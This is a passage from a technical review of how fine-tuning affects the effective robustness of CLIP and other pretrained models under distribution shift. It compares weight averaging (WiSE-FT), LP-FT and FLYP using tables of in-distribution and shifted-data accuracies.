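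The effect of pretraining set size by itself is also unclear. The OpenAI and LAION-2B sets differ in size by a factor of five, yet the losses are almost identical. A closer comparison uses two CLIP models trained on different amounts of LAION data, without the extra ImageNet stage. The model trained on 400 million pictures fell from 50.2% to 19.0%, and the one trained on 2 billion fell from 53.5% to 16.1%. The model with more data lost more, but both fell by more than half.

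These results are compatible with the finding that more pretraining data gives a higher peak in ρ. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or more than a million ImageNet images, and mostly trained only the last layer of their largest networks. The severe losses that Hwang and colleagues found came from training the whole network, in two cases on 10,000 images or fewer (ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A). A large pretraining set can provide useful features that are then destroyed by fine-tuning the whole network on a small dataset.

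### Language and vision-language models

In language models, how the last layer is initialized may also matter. Boglioni and colleagues point out that recent studies found fine-tuned language models generalizing well under shift, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' results. But those studies phrased the task as text, so the model could answer with its existing word predictions instead of a new, randomly initialized layer. According to the theory of feature distortion, a good starting layer should reduce the damage, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

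*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with giving a model examples in its input. It uses formal languages, sets of strings generated by fixed grammar rules, because researchers can calculate exactly how far apart two such languages are. The models learned one language and were then tested on five others at increasing distances. Fine-tuning was better on the original language, but the two methods did about equally well on the others, and both succeeded only on the nearest one. Fine-tuning would therefore have the lower ρ under any baseline that rises with accuracy on the original language. This agrees with the question-answering results, in which models given examples in their input were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. The pattern was less clear in natural language, where the models may already have seen the test data.

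Vision-language models can also gain unevenly from fine-tuning. In *TurtleAI* (2026), models write programs that draw a given picture. Fine-tuning improved all the tested models on one shifted set, DSReal. On a second set, made up of hand-drawn pictures, it helped the weaker models noticeably but did little for Qwen2-VL-72B, which is larger and was already moderately good. These changes measure only relative robustness, because there is no fitted baseline. The fine-tuned Qwen2-VL models also got worse at two general programming tests, and the smaller 7-billion-parameter version declined more. ρ doesn't measure this forgetting, because the tests cover a different task.

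## Whether fine-tuning methods can keep effective robustness

Plain fine-tuning makes CLIP more accurate on ImageNet but removes much of its effective robustness (ρ), and none of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried prevented this kind of loss. Three later methods do better on shifted data, though that alone doesn't show that they keep ρ. WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, LP-FT trains the last layer before the rest of the network, and FLYP fine-tunes with the same loss as in pretraining.

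### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, start from a model that can already do the task zero-shot. If θ₀ stands for its weights and θ₁ for the weights after ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT uses

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

The mixing weight α runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Mixing the two produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than either model, and trying another α requires no new training.

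Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The class scores are then linear in the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model correctly chooses "lemon". This works if the model that is right also tends to have the bigger gap between its top two scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that these gaps were larger for the zero-shot model on shifted data and for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

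It is more surprising that averaging works when fine-tuning changes every layer, because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights gives a network that does no better than chance. Here both sets of weights come from the same training run, and accuracy stays high everywhere on the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues only partly explain why.

They judge robustness relative to a baseline by plotting their models against the testbed of Taori and colleagues, but their tables give only accuracies. The table below covers their largest CLIP model, with all layers fine-tuned. The last column comes from applying the ImageNet-V2 line of Andreassen and colleagues to the published accuracies.

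| α | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | ρ on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 73.3 | +5.8 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.5 | 77.1 | +3.3 |
| 0.40 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 77.3 | +2.3 |
| 0.50 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | +1.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 74.1 | +0.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 | −0.1 |

The rows for α = 0.40 and α = 1 are the most informative, because both models score 86.2% on ImageNet. The averaged model (α = 0.40) is 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 and 8.7 points more accurate on average across the five shifts. The largest gain is 15.3 points, on ImageNet-A. Since the ID accuracies are equal, these gains are also the differences in ρ under any baseline, so weight averaging keeps robustness that plain fine-tuning loses.

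The method keeps only part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, ρ falls almost steadily as α rises, and less than a third of the zero-shot model's advantage remains at α = 0.5. The same calculation gives similar results for five other models, including Google's ALIGN and a network pretrained on JFT. Across all six models, ρ on ImageNet-V2 ranged from 3.6 to 6.5 points for the zero-shot model, 1.8 to 3.0 at α = 0.5, and −0.1 to 1.8 after plain fine-tuning.

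On CIFAR-10.1, there seems to be no effective robustness to keep. Averaging raised accuracy there from 95.9% to 97.6%, but it also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 98.6% to 99.3%. The fitted line predicts 95.5% and 97.5%, so both models lie close to it, and the higher CIFAR-10 accuracy explains the whole gain. On the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, in-distribution accuracy hardly changed (73.3% to 73.0%), while accuracy in the worst region rose from 46.0% to 49.5%.

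Picking the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model in the table at random for each image, with equal probability, would give 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 73.7% on ImageNet-V2, for a ρ of +3.1. Weight averaging at α = 0.5 has a lower ρ of +1.8, although it is more than five points more accurate on both tests. At α = 0.15, weight averaging has about the same ImageNet accuracy as the random mixture but a higher ρ of +4.2, with scores of 81.9% on ImageNet and 75.4% on ImageNet-V2.

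### Whether averaging is just stopping early

A skeptic could say that using a mixing weight of 0.4 is just an indirect way of fine-tuning less. Even without mixing, ρ is higher partway through fine-tuning, so a method that moves the model only part of the way would seem to preserve it.

Wortsman and colleagues tried fine-tuning with lower learning rates, for fewer epochs (passes through the data), with early stopping, and with a penalty on moving away from the zero-shot weights. None of these matched the best points on the WiSE-FT curve. Early-stopped models, for example, were less accurate under shift than weight-averaged models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The only alternative that did as well as WiSE-FT also averaged weights, by keeping a running average of them during fine-tuning. When this average started from the zero-shot weights, its results fell on the same curve.

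The same experiments show that robustness after plain fine-tuning is sensitive to the learning rate. Learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart after ten epochs, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy can't tell which model is more robust.

So averaging gives a better tradeoff between ID accuracy and ρ than stopping early does. But ρ still declines as the averaged model gets closer to the fine-tuned one, at least on ImageNet-V2, and no α gives both the fine-tuned model's ID accuracy and the zero-shot model's ρ.

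### Training the last layer first

LP-FT trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole network with the probe as its initial last layer. Kumar and colleagues proposed it for robustness because, in their theory, a poor initial last layer causes feature distortion. They prove that with perfect pretrained features, LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout training, while fine-tuning from a random last layer always has some. They could not prove a similar result for imperfect features, the case that matters in practice.

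The measured changes fit the explanation. On an animal dataset, plain fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. With LP-FT the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Averaged over all their datasets, the accuracies were:

| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

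Kumar and colleagues count LP-FT as the best method on all ten shifts. On one of them, its accuracy is lower than the linear probe's (62.3% against 63.2%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

The reported results are accuracies, not ρ, and averages over such different tasks could not share a baseline, so individual shifts are more useful. For networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, LP-FT raised OOD accuracy from 82.4% to 90.7% while ID accuracy rose only from 97.3% to 97.5%, so almost all of the OOD gain must be a gain in ρ. On satellite images from other continents, OOD accuracy rose from 32.0% to 36.8% even though ID accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.8%, so ρ rose for any baseline that increases with ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the fitted line gives a ρ of −0.2 for plain fine-tuning and +0.6 for LP-FT, both within sampling error of zero.

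Early stopping can't explain these results either. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose plain fine-tuning's stopping point and learning rate on the OOD test data, its average OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%. The linear probe, tuned the same way, reached 67.1%.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

FLYP is short for "finetune like you pretrain". Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, turn each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and continue CLIP's original training on the resulting pairs. For a batch of B pairs, the image encoder turns picture i into a vector fᵢ of length 1, and the text encoder turns its caption into a vector gᵢ of length 1. The loss is

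L = −Σᵢ ln[exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ)] − Σᵢ ln[exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ·gᵢ)]

The first sum is small when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when each caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP instead trains a classifier on the image vectors and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

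Goyal and colleagues don't really know why FLYP works. Updating the text encoder is not enough, since updating it with the usual classification loss gave worse results than FLYP. Freezing the text encoder also made FLYP worse, by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 points OOD on iWildCam. FLYP's loss also has an apparent flaw. If a batch contains two pictures of lemons, the loss pushes each picture away from the other's caption, even though that caption is correct. But removing the terms that do this lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumor-detection task.

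Their experiments compare the main methods on one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with and without weight averaging. They measure accuracy without fitting a baseline, but the line Crabbé and colleagues fitted to the average of the same five ImageNet shifts gives an approximate ρ for each method. In the table, τ is relative to the zero-shot model.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
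|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | +29.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe | 79.9 | 57.2 | +18.1 | −1.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | +13.9 | −3.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | +19.1 | +1.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | +17.8 | +1.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning, averaged | 82.5 | 61.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| LP-FT, averaged | 82.1 | 61.8 | +20.0 | +3.1 |
| FLYP, averaged | 82.9 | 63.2 | +20.4 | +4.5 |

The scores for zero-shot CLIP and LP-FT are within a point of those in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*.

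Every method that raises ID accuracy also lowers ρ by about ten points or more from the zero-shot model's value. The better methods beat plain fine-tuning by four to six points of ρ at similar or higher ID accuracy. They keep about two thirds of the zero-shot model's ρ, a much larger share than on ImageNet-V2. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes robustness most completely on close replications.

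FLYP leads LP-FT mainly in accuracy rather than effective robustness. With averaging, it beats LP-FT by 1.4 points on the shifted sets, but its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for about one of those points. Without averaging, it has slightly lower OOD accuracy than LP-FT and a lower ρ. FLYP with averaging is probably still the best choice for someone who wants the most accurate model, since it has the highest ID and OOD accuracy in the table. On iWildCam, FLYP also had the highest scores, 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD, against 49.7 and 34.7 for LP-FT, though the OOD difference is within the margin of error.

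### Choosing the mixing weight

Weight averaging requires choosing a setting, α, and the choice can determine which method performs best. Goyal and colleagues choose α by accuracy on ID validation data, so the shifted test sets don't influence the choice. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. They also report an "optimal" α, picked separately for each column of test results.

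The optimal rows combine results from different values of α, so no single model achieves them. For the largest CLIP model, they list 87.1% on ImageNet and an average of 77.4% under shift. The model reaches 87.1% on ImageNet at an α of 0.60 to 0.70, where its average under shift is only 74.9% to 76.0%. It reaches 77.4% under shift at an α of 0.35, where its ImageNet accuracy is 85.7%.

Choosing α on OOD data would make WiSE-FT look better than it should in a comparison. For ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found the highest average accuracy under shift, 63.5%, at α = 0.40, where ImageNet accuracy was 80.5%. ID accuracy peaked at 82.6% for α = 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and accuracy under shift fell from 61.4% to 59.8% over that range. A WiSE-FT model tuned on the shifted sets would therefore seem to beat averaged FLYP (63.5% against 63.2%), although FLYP leads by about two points when both methods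 use ID data to choose α. The distortion is larger in ρ, which is +23.7 at α = 0.40 and +18.2 at α = 0.70 when measured against the baseline of Crabbé and colleagues.

Choosing α to maximize ρ itself would be pointless on ImageNet-V2. The search would return α = 0, the zero-shot model.

The fixed value of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise. For both CLIP models, its average OOD accuracy is only half a point below that of the optimal α. Wortsman and colleagues chose it after seeing results on these test sets, so the choice isn't completely independent of them, but a round number that works for many models leaves little room for overfitting. For ALIGN, however, it raised accuracy under shift by 3.4 points over plain fine-tuning but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points.

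### A comparison from 2026

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with several of these methods and with TPGM and SPD, two newer methods that keep the weights close to their pretrained values. Here τ is each method's average OOD accuracy, from their summary, minus the zero-shot value. The last three columns come from their results on individual test sets, with ρ again measured from the line of Andreassen and colleagues.

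| Method | ImageNet (%) | Reported OOD average (%) | τ (points) | Average of ImageNet-V2, R and Sketch (%) | τ on these three (points) | ρ on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.35 | 57.44 | 0.00 | 55.58 | 0.00 | +6.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86 | 56.59 | −0.85 | 55.98 | +0.40 | +1.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20 | 58.05 | +0.61 | 56.06 | +0.48 | +3.6 |
| FLYP | 72.15 | 55.32 | −2.12 | 56.27 | +0.69 | +2.6 |
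| TPGM | 74.13 | 57.56 | +0.12 | 56.90 | +1.32 | +1.4 |
| SPD | 73.68 | 57.53 | +0.09 | 56.59 | +1.01 | +1.3 |

The reported averages give τ but not ρ. The change in ρ is τ minus the OOD gain that an ordinary model would make from the same rise in ID accuracy, and estimating that gain requires a baseline. WiSE-FT raised ID accuracy by almost seven points. If an ordinary model would gain four points of OOD accuracy from the same rise, WiSE-FT's τ of +0.61 means that ρ fell by 3.4 points. If it would gain only half a point, ρ rose slightly. Plain fine-tuning and FLYP lowered OOD accuracy while raising ID accuracy, so ρ fell, but the averages don't show by how much.

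The reported average also seems to be the mean of two other published numbers, average accuracy on the three ImageNet shifts and average accuracy on eight other tasks, such as recognizing car models, flowers and pets. It equals that mean for nine of the eleven models in the summary and is off by about 0.2 points for the other two, WiSE-FT and SPD. No baseline for ImageNet shifts applies to such a mixture. Including the other tasks also explains why FLYP ranks last among these methods. FLYP is slightly ahead of WiSE-FT on the three shifts alone, but it lost accuracy on other tasks, most of all on car models, where it dropped from 51.5% to 33.7%. That matters to anyone who wants to keep a general-purpose model, but it isn't a loss of robustness on ImageNet.

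On ImageNet-V2, the methods with higher ID accuracy have lower ρ almost without exception. This looks much more like different stopping points on one path than the results of Wortsman and colleagues do. But WiSE-FT did surprisingly badly here. Choosing randomly between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models for each image, with the probability set to match WiSE-FT's 70.2% on ImageNet, would average about 55.8% on the three shifts, compared with WiSE-FT's 56.1%. In the original experiments, weight averaging beat a random choice with equal probabilities by about six points under shift. A different mixing weight or different training settings could explain the discrepancy, so this comparison is weak evidence against weight averaging. It is also weak evidence for how the other methods rank, because their averages on the three shifts are within a point of each other.

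### Language models

Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. They cite a text-generation study by Hewitt and colleagues, which combined models' outputs instead of their weights to reduce the trade-off between performance on ordinary and shifted data. This mostly worked better than distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging outputs also gave a good balance of ID and OOD accuracy for images, but it takes twice as much computation as WiSE-FT because both models must run on every input.
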